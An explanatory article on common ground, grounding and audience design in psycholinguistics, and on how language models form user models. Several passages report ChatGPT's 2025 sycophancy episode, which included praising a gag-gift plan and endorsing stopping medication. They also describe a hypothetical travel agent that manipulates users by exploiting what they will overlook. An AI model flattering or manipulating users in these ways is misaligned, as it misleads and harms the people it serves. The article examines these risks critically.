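# Grounding theory and the risks of language models that model their users' minds

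## What are common ground, theory of mind and a user model?

Common ground is what the people in a conversation assume they share, and assume the others also regard as shared. The term comes from pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context. Speakers rely on common ground in nearly everything they say. For example, "she did it" means little to a listener who doesn't know who "she" is. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now take part in conversations too, and they form estimates of what a user knows, believes and wants. Psychologists call the human ability to make such estimates theory of mind, and computer scientists call a system's estimates about its user a user model.

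A user model can help the person it describes, since a system that tracks what a beginner doesn't know can explain those things. The same information can also help a system flatter or mislead that person.

An exchange from April 2025 illustrates how much there is to estimate about a user. A Reddit user reported showing ChatGPT a plan to sell literal "shit on a stick" as a gag gift. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong*, ChatGPT called the idea genius and "viral gold" and suggested investing $30,000.

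To answer well, the chatbot would have had to guess whether the user was joking. If so, a joke in return would have been a good answer. If the user was even half serious, the chatbot would also have had to guess whether they wanted an appraisal or encouragement, what they already knew about selling novelty gifts, and whether the $30,000 was spare cash or their savings. A short message about a product rarely makes any of this clear. A friend would ask "You're not serious, are you?", and after the answer both of them would know whether the user was serious, and know that the other knew.

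### Common ground and mutual belief

Two people can have the same information without it being common ground between them. Bart Geurts's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2024) gives an example. Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men now have the information, but neither knows that the other has it. If Betty instead addresses one email to both of them, her visit becomes common ground between Fred and Barney.

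A little notation helps here. Write B(Fred, p) for "Fred believes p", where p is any statement. Beliefs can nest, so B(Fred, B(Barney, p)) means that Fred believes that Barney believes p. Fred and Barney *mutually believe* p, written M(Fred, Barney, p), when the following hold:

- Level 1: both believe p.
- Level 2: both believe that level 1 holds.
- Level 3: both believe that level 2 holds, and so on upward.

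Theorists disagree about how many levels common ground requires. Some stop at three, while others allow infinitely many. The infinite version is a neat definition but psychologically awkward, because people don't seem to have infinitely many beliefs about Betty's travel plans. Geurts finds the arguments for it weak, at least where common ground consists of actual beliefs. Even a few levels become unmanageable if people have to check each proposition separately. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, four levels expand into 30 separate propositions for two people and more than 11,000 for nine tourists and their guide.

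People don't work through endless levels of "I know that you know that I know" before meeting for lunch. In *Common ground*, a chapter of *Using Language*, Clark (1996) prefers an account that goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, in which common ground rests on a *shared basis*. Clark imagines that he and his son are on a beach, examining a conch shell. The scene in front of them is the basis, and it meets three conditions: both are aware of it, it indicates to each that both are aware of it, and it indicates to each that there is a shell between them. They could work out the higher levels from this basis, but they don't have to.

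The basis also has to be the same for both people. Suppose a father and son both believe it is settled that the father will be home at six. The father believes this because of a note his son never read, and the son believes it because of a note his father never received. Their beliefs match, but on Clark's account neither is justified in treating the belief as mutual.

In a chat, the visible conversation is the obvious candidate for a shared basis. If the user types "this is a joke, play along" and the chatbot answers "As a joke pitch, then", both sides can see that the pitch is a joke. Neither has to believe that the product will sell. Geurts notes that the philosopher Robert Stalnaker bases common ground on acceptance, which means treating something as true for the purposes of the conversation. People usually believe what they accept, but they don't have to. *Grounding* is the process by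 which two parties establish that they have understood each other well enough for present purposes. The contribution model is a theory of the steps people take to do this, turn by turn.

Now take away the exchange about the joke. Suppose the chatbot merely estimates, from the user's tone, that the user believes the product will make money (call that p), and the user has no idea that it has done so. This is one-sided *belief-tracking*:

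- B(model, B(user, p)) holds.
- B(user, B(model, B(user, p))) does not.

A machine "believes" something, in the sense used here, if it holds an estimate and its output depends on that estimate, whether or not it has inner experience.

One-sided tracking is harmless in itself, and teachers do it routinely. But deception depends on this kind of gap, as in another of Clark's examples. To get his son to a surprise party, a father tells him that the neighbors have a new dog to show him. Let p be "the neighbors have a new dog". The son believes that he and his father mutually believe p, or B(son, M(father, son, p)). The father has to keep track of both his son's belief and the fact that there is no dog, so his state is B(father, B(son, M(father, son, p))) together with B(father, not p).

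The son's half would look exactly the same if the dog were real. More generally, Clark notes that nobody has direct access to common ground. Each person acts on their own belief about what is in it, and that belief can be wrong without feeling wrong. A user who thinks a chatbot has understood the plan and honestly likes it is in the same position.

### Theory of mind and the false-belief task

The father needs a theory of mind to carry out his surprise. Premack and Woodruff (1978), in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, introduced the term for the ability to attribute mental states, such as purposes and beliefs, to oneself and others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe these states directly, and because a system of inferences about them can predict what others will do. To test whether an adult chimpanzee had this ability, they showed it videotapes of a person facing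 a problem, such as being locked in a cage, and then offered it photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as a key. The chimpanzee consistently chose the correct photograph.

That result is suggestive, but a chimpanzee might also pick the key because keys go with locks. A cleaner test needs a case where the right prediction about a person differs from what the facts alone would suggest. Psychologists found one in the *false-belief task*, which *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) traces to work with children published in 1983. In the best-known version, as Leslie (2000) tells it, Sally puts her marble in a basket, covers it and leaves. While she is away, Ann moves the marble to a box. The child is then asked where Sally will look for it when she comes back.

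The answer is the basket. To get there, a child has to combine Sally's desire (she wants the marble) with her belief (she thinks it is where she left it), and has to keep that belief apart from the child's own knowledge:

- B(child, the marble is in the box)
- B(child, B(Sally, the marble is in the basket))

A child who considers only where the marble is will say "the box". Keller and Eisenmann say this ability develops at roughly ages four to six.

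The standard test of theory of mind measures one-sided tracking, because Sally doesn't know that anyone is following her beliefs. A child can pass without establishing any common ground with her, and so can a language model given the same story as text. A good score shows that the system can predict what follows from someone's mistaken belief, but not whether it would use the prediction to tell Sally where the marble is or to take advantage of her mistake.

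### What a user model is, and where it sits

*Distinguishing User Models from Discourse Models* (Wahlster, 1988) defines a user model as a knowledge source containing explicit assumptions about all aspects of the user that may be relevant to how a system conducts a dialog. This definition is meant to exclude plain data. For example, if a company database lists Mr. Jones's bonus as 40, a program can answer "40" when he asks about it without having a user model.

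Wahlster's tutoring program needs a user model. The program asks for the capital of California, and the user answers San Francisco. The program records this belief as B(system, B(user, San Francisco is the capital)). It then corrects the user, removes the entry and, after giving the right answer, records that the user believes the capital is Sacramento. At first only the program is tracking the mistaken belief, but its immediate correction makes the user aware of the mistake too.

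In a system like Wahlster's, engineers decided the format and location of each entry, but a language model can form a user model without anyone designing a place for it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) therefore defines the user model more loosely, as the set of inferences a language model makes about the user during their interaction. These inferences can be in the model's activations, a stored profile or written text, and their location strongly affects who can inspect them.

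*Activations* are the numbers that a neural network computes as it processes a conversation. Users cannot see them, and researchers need special tools to interpret them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that the model's inferences have no fixed position in the text, which makes them harder to find. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that reading them correctly means identifying who the model believes the user to be, which may not be who the user is. If a retired accountant writes like a teenager and the model takes her for one, "teenager" is the correct description of the user model, and the answers she gets may be worse as a result.

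A *stored profile*, such as ChatGPT's memory, persists from one conversation to the next. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* describes saved memories as details that users have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember, and says that the chatbot can also draw on past chats. But Zannettou (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analyzed 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96% of them without being asked. About half (52%) contained psychological insights about the user. Most entries (84%) were directly grounded in what the user had said, so the lack of a request is a bigger problem than invented content.

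The third form is *written text*, which the system can produce during a conversation. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant trained to draft an answer, write out the reply it expects from the user, and revise the draft if that reply is a complaint. In one example, an ordinary model immediately answers a writing request with a long draft that misses the point, and the user has to read three drafts and write two corrections. The trained assistant first asks what tone the user wants. It then drafts privately, predicts that the user will find one section weak, and fixes that section before showing the draft. The user accepts the first draft they see. The predicted reply is a user model in plain English, but the user never sees it.

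### Human ratings, sycophancy and manipulation

Training strongly affects how a system uses its picture of the user. Keller and Eisenmann describe the usual stages. A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. Developers then train it on examples of following instructions. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rate the model's outputs, and another round of training makes it more likely to produce the kind of response they preferred.

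Companies combine such ratings with other signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company considers factors such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update's training had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It began withdrawing the update on April 28.

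A thumbs-up records that an answer pleased someone, but not why. Someone with a bad business plan may click it because the answer's criticism saves them $30,000 or because the answer calls them a genius, and the two clicks look identical in the data.

*Sycophancy* is agreeing with, flattering or validating a user when the case calls for correction, qualification or disagreement. Praising a good plan is therefore not sycophantic. OpenAI's short description, quoted by Willison (2025), was "overly flattering or agreeable". Sycophancy can also go beyond compliments. OpenAI wrote that the updated model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* mentions a report that ChatGPT had endorsed a user's decision to stop taking their medication.

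*Manipulation* is influence that works by bypassing or subverting a person's own reasoning, often covertly. Wahlster gave a good example in 1988, while making a point about terminology. An automated travel agent is meant to sell trips to two well-known resorts. When the user asks for the cheapest trips, the system lists those two first, then eight other places whose names it assumes the user won't recognize. Its user model now includes the assumption that the user has taken in only the two resorts. If the user later discovers that one of the other trips was cheaper and better, and complains, the agent can truthfully reply that it mentioned the place.

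This exchange contains no flattery and need not contain any false statements. The trick works because the system accurately estimates what the user will miss. Sycophancy doesn't require a user model or an attempt to steer the user. For example, a program that called every business plan brilliant would be sycophantic without either. The two failures can occur together, as when a salesman uses compliments to close a deal, but they need separate measurements because a system that stopped flattering users could still behave like the travel agent.

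The travel agent and the tutor rely on the same ability. Nguyen (2025), in *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, observes that people can use theory of mind to deceive and exploit others more effectively, and warns that more advanced theory of mind in language models could make deception more targeted. The early evidence on flattery was modest. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's memory of a user had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. A better user model could make an assistant a better partner, or a better flatterer and manipulator. An assistant that correctly infers how badly someone wants their business to succeed can use that knowledge to break bad news gently, or to choose the compliment that would get them to spend the money.

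## How do two people establish that they have understood each other?

Grounding is easiest to see when something goes slightly wrong. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, give an example from a corpus of recorded British conversation. A man they call Alan asks a woman they call Barbara, "Now, um, do you and your husband have a j- car." Barbara says, "Have a car?" Alan says, "Yeah", and Barbara answers, "No".

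On the standard theory of speech acts, Alan asked his question when he uttered the sentence. Clark and Brennan think he hadn't yet managed to ask Barbara anything, because her reply shows that she hadn't understood him. In their view, he succeeded only after he had confirmed "have a car" and she had gone on to answer. They concede that "ask" can mean either uttering a question or getting it understood. Someone who says "Are you coming?" to a person who can't hear it has asked only in the first sense.

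### The contribution model

In *Contributing to Discourse*, Clark and Schaefer (1989) call a successful act of this kind a *contribution* and divide it into two phases. In the presentation phase, Alan offers an utterance for Barbara to consider. He assumes that if she gives strong enough evidence, he can believe she understands what he means. In the acceptance phase, Barbara gives evidence that she believes she understands, and she assumes that Alan will believe it too once he registers it. Alan's first sentence is the presentation. The acceptance phase contains "Have a car?" and "Yeah", and it ends when Barbara starts her answer.

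Alan and Barbara are trying to reach the *grounding criterion*, the point at which speaker and listener mutually believe that the listener has understood what the speaker meant well enough for current purposes. If u stands for "Barbara has understood Alan well enough for current purposes", they are aiming for M(Alan, Barbara, u). Barbara's understanding alone isn't enough. If she had understood perfectly and stared at the wall, u would have been true, but Alan would have had no reason to believe it.

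At the end of a presentation, the listener may believe she is in any of four states:

- State 0: she didn't notice that the speaker said anything.
- State 1: she noticed that he said something, but didn't hear it correctly.
- State 2: she heard it correctly, but didn't understand it.
- State 3: she understood what he meant.

A listener can be in different states for different parts of one sentence. Clark and Brennan put Barbara in state 3 for the first part of Alan's question and state 2 for the end, so she queries only the end, and Alan can answer her with one word. In another recording, a man asks "how much does Norman get off" and his partner says "pardon". That reply signals state 1, so the man repeats the whole question, and this time his partner says "oh, only Friday and Monday". Clark and Schaefer point out that if the partner had answered "about six hundred pounds a month", he would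 have revealed a misunderstanding while believing he was in state 3.

### What counts as evidence

Clark and Brennan argue that people look for positive evidence of understanding as well as signs of trouble. Clark and Schaefer find that several earlier models, including Stalnaker's account of assertion, let speakers assume that listeners have understood unless someone objects. But people who watched only for signs of trouble would often accept information with little justification. Clark and Brennan describe three common kinds of positive evidence.

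*Acknowledgments* are responses such as "uh huh", "yeah", "gosh" or a nod. By giving one, the listener passes up a chance to ask for a repair, which implies that she thinks she has understood so far. Clark and Schaefer cite an analysis of turns of 30 words or more in the same British corpus, in which listeners gave an acknowledgment after a median interval of nine words.

A *relevant next turn* can carry more information. By answering a question, a listener shows that she needed no repair, that she took the utterance as a question, and roughly which question she took it to be. The speaker can then spot a mistake that the listener hasn't noticed. When Miss Dimple asks Chico Marx where she can get a hold of him, he says he doesn't know because he's very ticklish, which shows that he took "get a hold of" to mean physically grabbing him.

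The most basic kind of evidence is *continued attention*. A speaker has some reason to think a listener is following as long as the listener keeps paying attention in the expected way, and good reason to doubt it if the listener looks puzzled or hangs up the phone.

### Why the checking stops

Demanding positive evidence of understanding seems to start an infinite regress. Barbara's "uh huh" is itself an utterance, so Alan ought to show that he has understood it, then Barbara ought to show that she has understood him, and so on.

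Clark and Schaefer propose that each round of acceptance requires weaker evidence than the one before. In one of their examples, a speaker gives a book's identification number, "F six two". The listener repeats it word for word, which is strong evidence. The speaker accepts the repetition with "yes", and the listener accepts the "yes" by saying "thanks very much", which also moves the conversation on, so nobody has to stop and confirm the thanks. Clark and Brennan add that continued attention and a relevant next turn need no separate presentation. Clark and Schaefer report that acceptance rarely takes more than two or three cycles.

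Under this solution, two people can't be certain that they have understood each other. Brennan (1998), in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, imagines Don emailing Michael to suggest lunch. If the email system sometimes loses messages, Don can't rely on the plan until Michael replies, Michael can't know that his reply arrived until Don confirms it, and Don can't know that his confirmation arrived. Traum, in *Computational Models of Grounding in Collaborative Systems*, cites proofs that no number of acknowledgments can guarantee perfect mutual belief over an unreliable channel.

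People can arrange lunch without conclusive evidence that they have understood each other, because they need only enough evidence for their current purposes. Someone who hates being stood up will want a firm reply, but can make do with less if he plans to be at the restaurant's bar anyway. Callers to British directory enquiries, who needed every digit right, repeated the number back word for word more than 70% of the time. Two people can also set different criteria in the same conversation. Clark and Brennan give the example of a father who keeps testing whether his five-year-old has understood the rules of a game, long after the boy thinks he understands them.

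### Least collaborative effort

Under an older principle of *least effort*, it was the speaker's job to find the shortest phrase that the listener would fully understand. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, found that real speakers often don't do this. When they are short of time, they say "what's-his-name" until the name comes to them. When they don't know what the listener knows, they try a description with a rising tone and wait to see whether the listener understands. One speaker got as far as "That tree has, uh, uh", and the listener supplied "tentworms".

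Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs proposed that two people in a conversation try to minimize their combined work, from the start of a contribution to its mutual acceptance. They called this the principle of *least collaborative effort*. A clumsy phrase can take less combined work than a careful one if the listener can easily fix it. The principle also explains why speakers prefer to correct their own slips. A self-correction may take a couple of words, while a correction by the listener usually takes extra turns.

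Their evidence came from a figure-matching experiment that researchers have since adapted for language models. Eight pairs of Stanford students took part. An opaque screen separated the two partners, who each had the same 12 tangrams, abstract silhouettes made from seven geometric shapes. One partner, the director, had the figures in a target order. The other, the matcher, had to put their own set in the same order, and the two could talk as much as they liked. Each pair did this six times, with a new order each time.

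On the first trial, one director described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". On the second it was "the person ice skating that has two arms?", and from the fourth trial on it was "the ice skater". Across all pairs, the average number of words directors used per figure fell from 41 on the first trial to 8 on the sixth, and the number of turns fell from 3.7 to about one. The students made errors on only 2% of placements, so the shorter descriptions were clear enough to identify the figures.

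Matchers helped create these descriptions. One director gave a long account of a person carrying what looked like an upside-down hat. The matcher asked, "The guy that's pointing to the left again?" The director accepted this and used "the guy pointing to the left" on the next trial.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs cite a 1966 experiment in which people who talked into a tape recorder shortened their descriptions less, which suggests that practice alone does not explain the shortening. Another possible explanation is elimination, since the last figure in an array is the only one left and hardly needs a description. Directors used 4.6 fewer words with each successive position in the array on the first trial, but only 0.4 fewer on the sixth. If elimination were the whole explanation, the drop should have been equally steep on every trial. Some of the difference is probably a floor effect, since a director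 who uses eight words has few left to cut. But the drop also shrank as a proportion of the words used. On a straight-line fit, descriptions went from roughly 66 words at the first position to 16 at the last on the first trial, and from 10 to 6 on the sixth.

In 1996 Brennan and Clark introduced the term *conceptual pact* for a temporary agreement between two people to think of an object in a particular way. In one of their studies, people in two different conversations had only about a 10% chance of choosing the same terms for the same common object, while people within a conversation tended to converge. Convergence alone doesn't prove a pact, because each person might reuse whatever words they last heard for the object. Researchers can test between the two explanations by changing the partner, since a pact holds only between the people who made it. *When conceptual pacts are broken* reports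 partner-specific effects on how listeners understand such expressions, which favors pacts, though researchers still dispute how much speakers consult a model of the particular listener.

### What typed chat removes

If people minimize joint effort, their methods should change with the medium, because the same signal can take little effort in one medium and a lot in another. Clark and Brennan list eight features of a medium that affect this effort. The table compares four of their media; their "typed chat" is a 1991 system that linked two people's terminals.

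| Feature | Face to face | Telephone | Typed chat | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both people share a physical setting | yes | no | no | no |
| They can see each other | yes | no | no | no |
| They can hear each other | yes | yes | no | no |
| Messages arrive as the sender produces them | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Both can send and receive at once | yes | yes | no | no |
| Turns stay in order | yes | yes | yes | no |
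| The receiver can reread a message | no | no | yes | yes |
| The sender can revise before sending | no | no | no | yes |

A chatbot window is much like that typed chat, except that users can revise a whole message before sending it. Typing removes nods, puzzled looks and tone of voice. It also makes an "okay" hard to time, and Clark and Brennan note that trying to type one may interrupt the other person. Changing speakers also takes more effort, so people try to do more in each turn.

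Most of the evidence of understanding therefore has to come from the next turn. A listener in the British recordings would have murmured something by about the ninth word of a long turn. Someone reading a 400-word answer from a chatbot may give no sign of confusion until they type again, and by then the misunderstanding may have affected everything that followed.

In the spoken problem-solving dialogues Traum examined, partners gave some grounding response to more than 93% of substantive turns, compared with 41% in dialogues from a text-based virtual world with a shared whiteboard. The tasks also differed, so the medium may not account for the whole gap.

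Brennan argues that when the partner is a computer, most of the extra work falls on the user. In her example, Don tries to copy two reports into a directory called "public", which he has forgotten to create. The computer writes the first report to a file named "public", then overwrites it with the second. After each command, Don sees only a prompt, which gives him no clue to how the computer interpreted the command. Brennan uses the term "shared context" for such cases and reserves "common ground" for people, because people can be mutually aware of what they share.

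### Do people really save joint effort?

In *Testing Dialogue Principles in Task-Oriented Dialogues*, Davies suspects that speakers mostly save their own effort. Davies analyzed 32 dialogues in which one person described a route and another drew it on a slightly different map. The coding covered what speakers did and what they should have done but didn't, such as checking that a landmark was on both maps.

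In one dialogue, the guide sends a partner to the top of a youth hostel without checking that the partner has one. When the partner objects that there is no youth hostel, the guide carries on with "Then about three inches", and the partner has to ask where the hostel was. Because the guide skipped one short question, the pair need several turns to recover.

Omissions like this were associated with less accurate routes. A pair's total effort did not predict accuracy, but how equally they shared it did. Effort did not fall with practice, although speakers got better at choosing when to check understanding.

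Davies also reinterprets an earlier experiment by Wilkes-Gibbs. Some participants had to learn a route well enough to direct a driver, while others had only to estimate how long the drive would take. Pairs with the same goal did equally well on a later test of the route, whichever goal they shared. Mixed pairs did worse, and the members who had to learn the route did particularly badly. Wilkes-Gibbs thought these members were flexibly adapting to their partners. Davies finds this view "rose-tinted" and thinks their partners were unwilling to do more work.

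Davies's conclusion is plausible, but the data don't establish it. Davies derives the same two predictions from both principles, that equal commitment matters and total effort doesn't, so confirming them gives no reason to prefer one principle over the other. As Davies acknowledges, the map task also repeats a type of problem with new content, so descriptions have less chance to get shorter than they do when the same 12 figures recur. The skipped checks are better evidence, but a guide who honestly misjudged what would save the pair time would have skipped them too. The youth hostel case does show that one partner can put in too little effort and leave the other to repair the misunderstanding.

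Traum objects that the contribution model is hard to build into a machine. Suppose someone says "Move the boxcar to Corning" and might then add "and load it with oranges". The two parts form one presentation if the listener says "ok" only after both, but two presentations if the listener says "ok" after each. A system that has heard only the first part can't tell whether the presentation is over, yet it has to decide what to do next. Clark and Schaefer themselves say that people can identify some of these boundaries only in retrospect, which is tolerable when describing a human conversation but awkward for a program that is taking part in one.

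Traum also doubts Clark and Schaefer's ranking of evidence, which puts word-for-word repetition at the top. A listener can repeat a sentence without understanding it, whereas a good paraphrase shows that they have grasped its meaning. The next turn is strong evidence only if it would make no sense without the previous one, as with a short answer to a question. Traum's alternative classifies each utterance as it arrives, for example as starting a unit, continuing it, acknowledging it or repairing it, and updates a record of whether that unit is grounded. A program can use this method, but the method has only two states, "grounded" and "ungrounded", which Traum admits is an oversimplification.

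### Understanding without agreement

Traum also avoids Clark and Schaefer's word "acceptance", because readers can take it to mean accepting that what the speaker said is true, which is more than Clark and Schaefer mean. Suppose Ann tells Bob p, that Connie is leaving her job. Once they have grounded her remark, they mutually believe that Bob has understood that Ann believes p. They don't yet have M(Ann, Bob, p), because Bob may think she is wrong.

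Disagreement can be excellent evidence of understanding. In one of Clark and Brennan's examples of a relevant next turn, one speaker asks, "Did you know mother had been drinking", and the other replies, "I don't think mother had been drinking at all". The second speaker plainly understands the question but rejects its premise. One pair in the figure-matching experiment never agreed on what a certain figure looked like, but both knew which one they meant by "your monk and my machine-gun".

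A chatbot could therefore show that it has followed a business plan by restating the costs and asking about the likely buyers, without praising the plan. Opening with a bare "yes" is riskier, because a user who has written "This can't fail" may take the "yes" as agreement when it was only an acknowledgment.

Signs of understanding can also be false. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs observe that listeners are under pressure to accept what they hear, because asking a question may offend the speaker or make the listener look incompetent, and always takes extra effort. Some listeners pretend to understand and hope to fill in the gaps later. A host who gives directions and gets a confident nod may not learn that the guest didn't understand them until the guest fails to arrive.

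## How far do speakers tailor what they say to the listener's knowledge?

A host can prevent some misunderstandings by giving directions that suit the guest. "Turn left at the old bakery" is fine for a guest who grew up in the town, but useless to a stranger if the bakery closed ten years ago. Researchers call it *audience design* when speakers tailor what they say to the listener's knowledge, needs or expectations.

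Psycholinguists, who study how people produce and understand language, mostly treat audience design as a way to be understood. Sociolinguists, who study how language varies between groups and situations, mostly treat it as a way to show solidarity with listeners or win their approval.

### Being understood and being liked

In 1982, Herbert Clark and Gregory Murphy described audience design, in which speakers tailor what they say to their listeners in order to be understood. To give good directions, the host has to judge what the guest knows. *Conversational Common Ground and Memory Processes in Language Production* (Horton and Gerrig, 2005) describes a shortcut that Clark and Catherine Marshall proposed in 1981. A speaker can treat something as shared if both people can perceive it (*physical co-presence*), if it has come up in their conversations (*linguistic co-presence*), or if both belong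 to a community whose members know it (*community membership*). The bakery direction relies on community membership.

Bell used the same term to explain changes of style in *Language style as audience design* (1984). Some of his best evidence came from New Zealand radio, where public stations sometimes shared a studio and a newscaster might alternate between them through the day. The newscasters consistently changed their style with the station. One feature Bell measured was the "t" between vowels, which some speakers voice so that "better" sounds like "bedder". In a later account, Bell points out that the institution, the mix of news, the studio and the attention paid to speech all stayed the same, so the audience seems to be the only plausible explanation. Bell reports in *Leaving Home* that across Auckland's stations, the higher the audience's social status, the closer the news sounded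 to the BBC.

Bell was arguing against the linguist William Labov, who held that style depends on how much attention people pay to their own speech. The main evidence for Labov's view was an experiment in which white noise in headphones stopped people from hearing themselves. Bell reanalyzed one speaker's results. When the speaker faced away from the interviewer, his standard pronunciations of the "th" in words like "thing" fell by 24 percentage points without noise and by 9 with it. The noise had no consistent effect on that sound. But for the "th" in words like "them", the noise had a larger effect than facing away (13 points against 4). These results are weak evidence because they come from one speaker and differ between the two sounds. The newscasters are much better evidence for Bell's view.

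Speakers can also shift their speech away from the listener and toward an absent group they want to identify with, which Bell calls *referee design*. New Zealand's prestige radio network, for example, modeled its language on a BBC service.

The listener could have followed the news without the word "bedder", so this kind of tailoring can succeed without improving anyone's understanding. A consultant who adopts a client's jargon may sound like an insider even if neither of them knows what a term like "synergy" means. A tutor who tells a confident student that he has mixed up two terms has fitted the explanation closely to what the student knows, though the student may not enjoy hearing it. A chatbot that copies a user's slang and enthusiasm has adapted to the user, but that is little evidence that it has understood the user's plan.

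### Do speakers start from their own view?

Psycholinguists disagree about how much speakers consult what the listener knows. Everyday conversation can't settle the question. People who talk to each other usually know many of the same things, so a speaker who ignored the listener and said whatever made sense to herself would often be understood anyway. Keysar (1997), in *Unconfounding Common Ground*, therefore proposed that experiments keep the information the same and vary only whether it is common ground.

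Horton and Keysar (1996) had used a design of this kind a year earlier, in *When do speakers take into account common ground?* The University of Edinburgh's teaching page *Audience design* illustrates it with triangles. A speaker has to describe a triangle and can also see a smaller one. In one condition the listener can see the smaller triangle too, so "the big triangle" is a sensible description. In the other, the smaller triangle is hidden from the listener, so "the triangle" is enough and "big" may confuse them.

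In Horton and Keysar's experiment, speakers with unlimited time called a triangle "big" when the listener could also see a smaller one, and left the word out otherwise. Under time pressure, their use of "big" no longer depended on what the listener could see. Horton and Keysar concluded that speakers plan an utterance without using common ground, then check the plan against it and fix any problems, and that speakers in a hurry skip the check.

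The result shows that taking the listener's view requires time or effort, but it is weaker evidence about the order of the steps. Galati and Brennan (2010), in *Attenuating information in spoken communication*, point out that audience design may appear late simply because information about the listener arrived late. A speaker might use all the available information from the start and still say "big" because it hadn't yet come to mind that the listener couldn't see one of the objects.

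Trying harder doesn't necessarily help speakers tailor what they say. The University of Edinburgh page describes a 2012 study by Wardlow Lane and Liersch, who offered speakers points or cash for keeping the hidden object secret. The reward made speakers more likely to give the object away by saying "big".

### The hidden candle

Listeners have the same difficulty. In *Taking Perspective in Conversation*, Keysar, Barr and colleagues (2000) seated 20 people, one at a time, at a rack of 16 slots, opposite a research assistant who told them how to rearrange the objects. The listener could see three candles, but a barrier hid the smallest from the assistant. When he said "the small candle", he could only have meant the smaller of the two he could see.

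Eye tracking showed that listeners first looked at the hidden object an average of 584 milliseconds before they first looked at the correct one. They also took an average of 1,449 milliseconds longer to settle on the correct object than in control trials, where something irrelevant, such as a toy monkey, filled the hidden slot. A few very slow trials inflated that average, but the medians still differed by 700 milliseconds. Listeners reached for the hidden object in 23% of the test trials, and picked it up and moved it in 17%. Nobody reached for the hidden object in the control trials.

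A second experiment tested whether some listeners had lost track of what the assistant could see. This time, 40 new participants put the objects into the hidden slots themselves, but they still reached for or grabbed the hidden object in 20% of test trials.

Keysar and colleagues call this an *egocentric heuristic*, a tendency to consider whatever fits the words from one's own point of view. They don't claim that listeners ignore common ground. In the five seconds before the critical instruction, listeners in the second experiment looked at shared objects more than hidden ones, as if preparing to choose among them. The researchers concede that their data fit two theories. Listeners might not use common ground at first, and then use it only to correct errors, or they might use it to treat hidden objects as less likely candidates without ruling them out.

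The experiment was also a hard test for listeners, because the hidden candle was the smallest of the three and, from where they sat, matched "the small candle" better than the correct one did. In more than three-quarters of test trials, the listener never reached for the wrong object. The study shows that people sometimes consider an object even when they know their partner can't see it. It doesn't show how often this causes trouble outside the laboratory, where, as Keysar and colleagues note, speakers usually tailor their words and partners can correct mistakes.

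### Telling the same story three times

Galati and Brennan had twenty students watch a Road Runner cartoon and tell the story three times, twice to one listener and once to another. Half of them told it to the same listener twice in a row and then to the new one, while the rest told it to the new listener second. The researchers asked for as much detail as possible every time.

The results suggest that speakers shorten a story because the listener has heard it. If they did so because they were used to telling it, both retellings should have been shorter. Speakers mentioned about 2.5 percentage points fewer of the cartoon's 85 events (roughly two events) to the listener who had already heard the story than to the new one, and used about 0.9 fewer words per event. The number of events and words didn't differ reliably between the first telling and the retelling to the new listener.

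The evidence on pronunciation was mixed. Speakers didn't shorten individual words for old listeners. But 40 other students who heard recordings of the same words from all three tellings rated the words spoken to old listeners as less clear (3.38 on a five-point scale) than those spoken to new listeners (3.67). This difference was only marginally significant when the researchers tested whether it held across different words.

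These effects are small, but they count against the idea that tailoring is always a late correction. Galati and Brennan explain them with a *one-bit* model of the listener, which records only whether the person has heard the story before. A speaker who has that fact in mind can adjust many things at once without considering what the listener remembers about each event in the story. They find similarly simple models in other cases, such as when a bilingual person sticks to the one language a listener understands.

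They also concede that keeping an elaborate, up-to-date model of a partner takes too much computation to guide speech automatically. Their experiment didn't measure when speakers used information about the listener. It also didn't separate what the listener knew from what speaker and listener mutually knew, because every listener who already knew the story had heard it from the same speaker. Separating the two would have required some listeners to hear the story first from somebody else.

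### Memory instead of mind-reading

A speaker needs a source for even a yes-or-no fact about what a listener knows. Clark and Marshall suggested that people keep a *reference diary*, a mental log of events and who was present for them. Horton and Gerrig doubt that anyone could maintain one. If Beth tells four friends that she is quitting her job, each friend would have to record that the others had heard and understood her, and do the same for everything else said that evening. It is also unclear whether a birthday party should have one diary entry or one for each gift.

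Horton and Gerrig propose that speakers tailor what they say mostly through ordinary memory. In their account, seeing or hearing a friend acts as a cue that makes the people and events associated with that friend easier to recall, through a fast and effortless process called *resonance*. Topics that come to mind this way will often be ones the friend knows about. A speaker can mention Patrick to a friend simply because he comes to mind, without having to think "she knows Patrick, and she knows that I know she does".

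They illustrate this with ten minutes from each of 40 recorded telephone calls between friends or relatives. In one, a woman complains that she can't study around Patrick, whom nobody has mentioned yet in the call. Her friend replies, "So you guys are still seeing each other?" The account also predicts mistakes, because a speaker may associate a person with a topic that the person knows nothing about. One caller says, "I told you about the shampoo", then immediately asks, "did I tell you?" The friend has never heard of the shampoo. Another caller can't remember whether she has told a friend about her new child, presumably because this friend is the sort of person she would have told.

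The transcripts don't show how speakers arrived at their words. Horton and Gerrig admit that a smooth mention of Patrick could have followed several seconds of deliberate planning while the friend was talking. They also accept that people sometimes reason explicitly about what a listener knows, as when a caller says he is trying to think whether his friend ever met a certain pilot.

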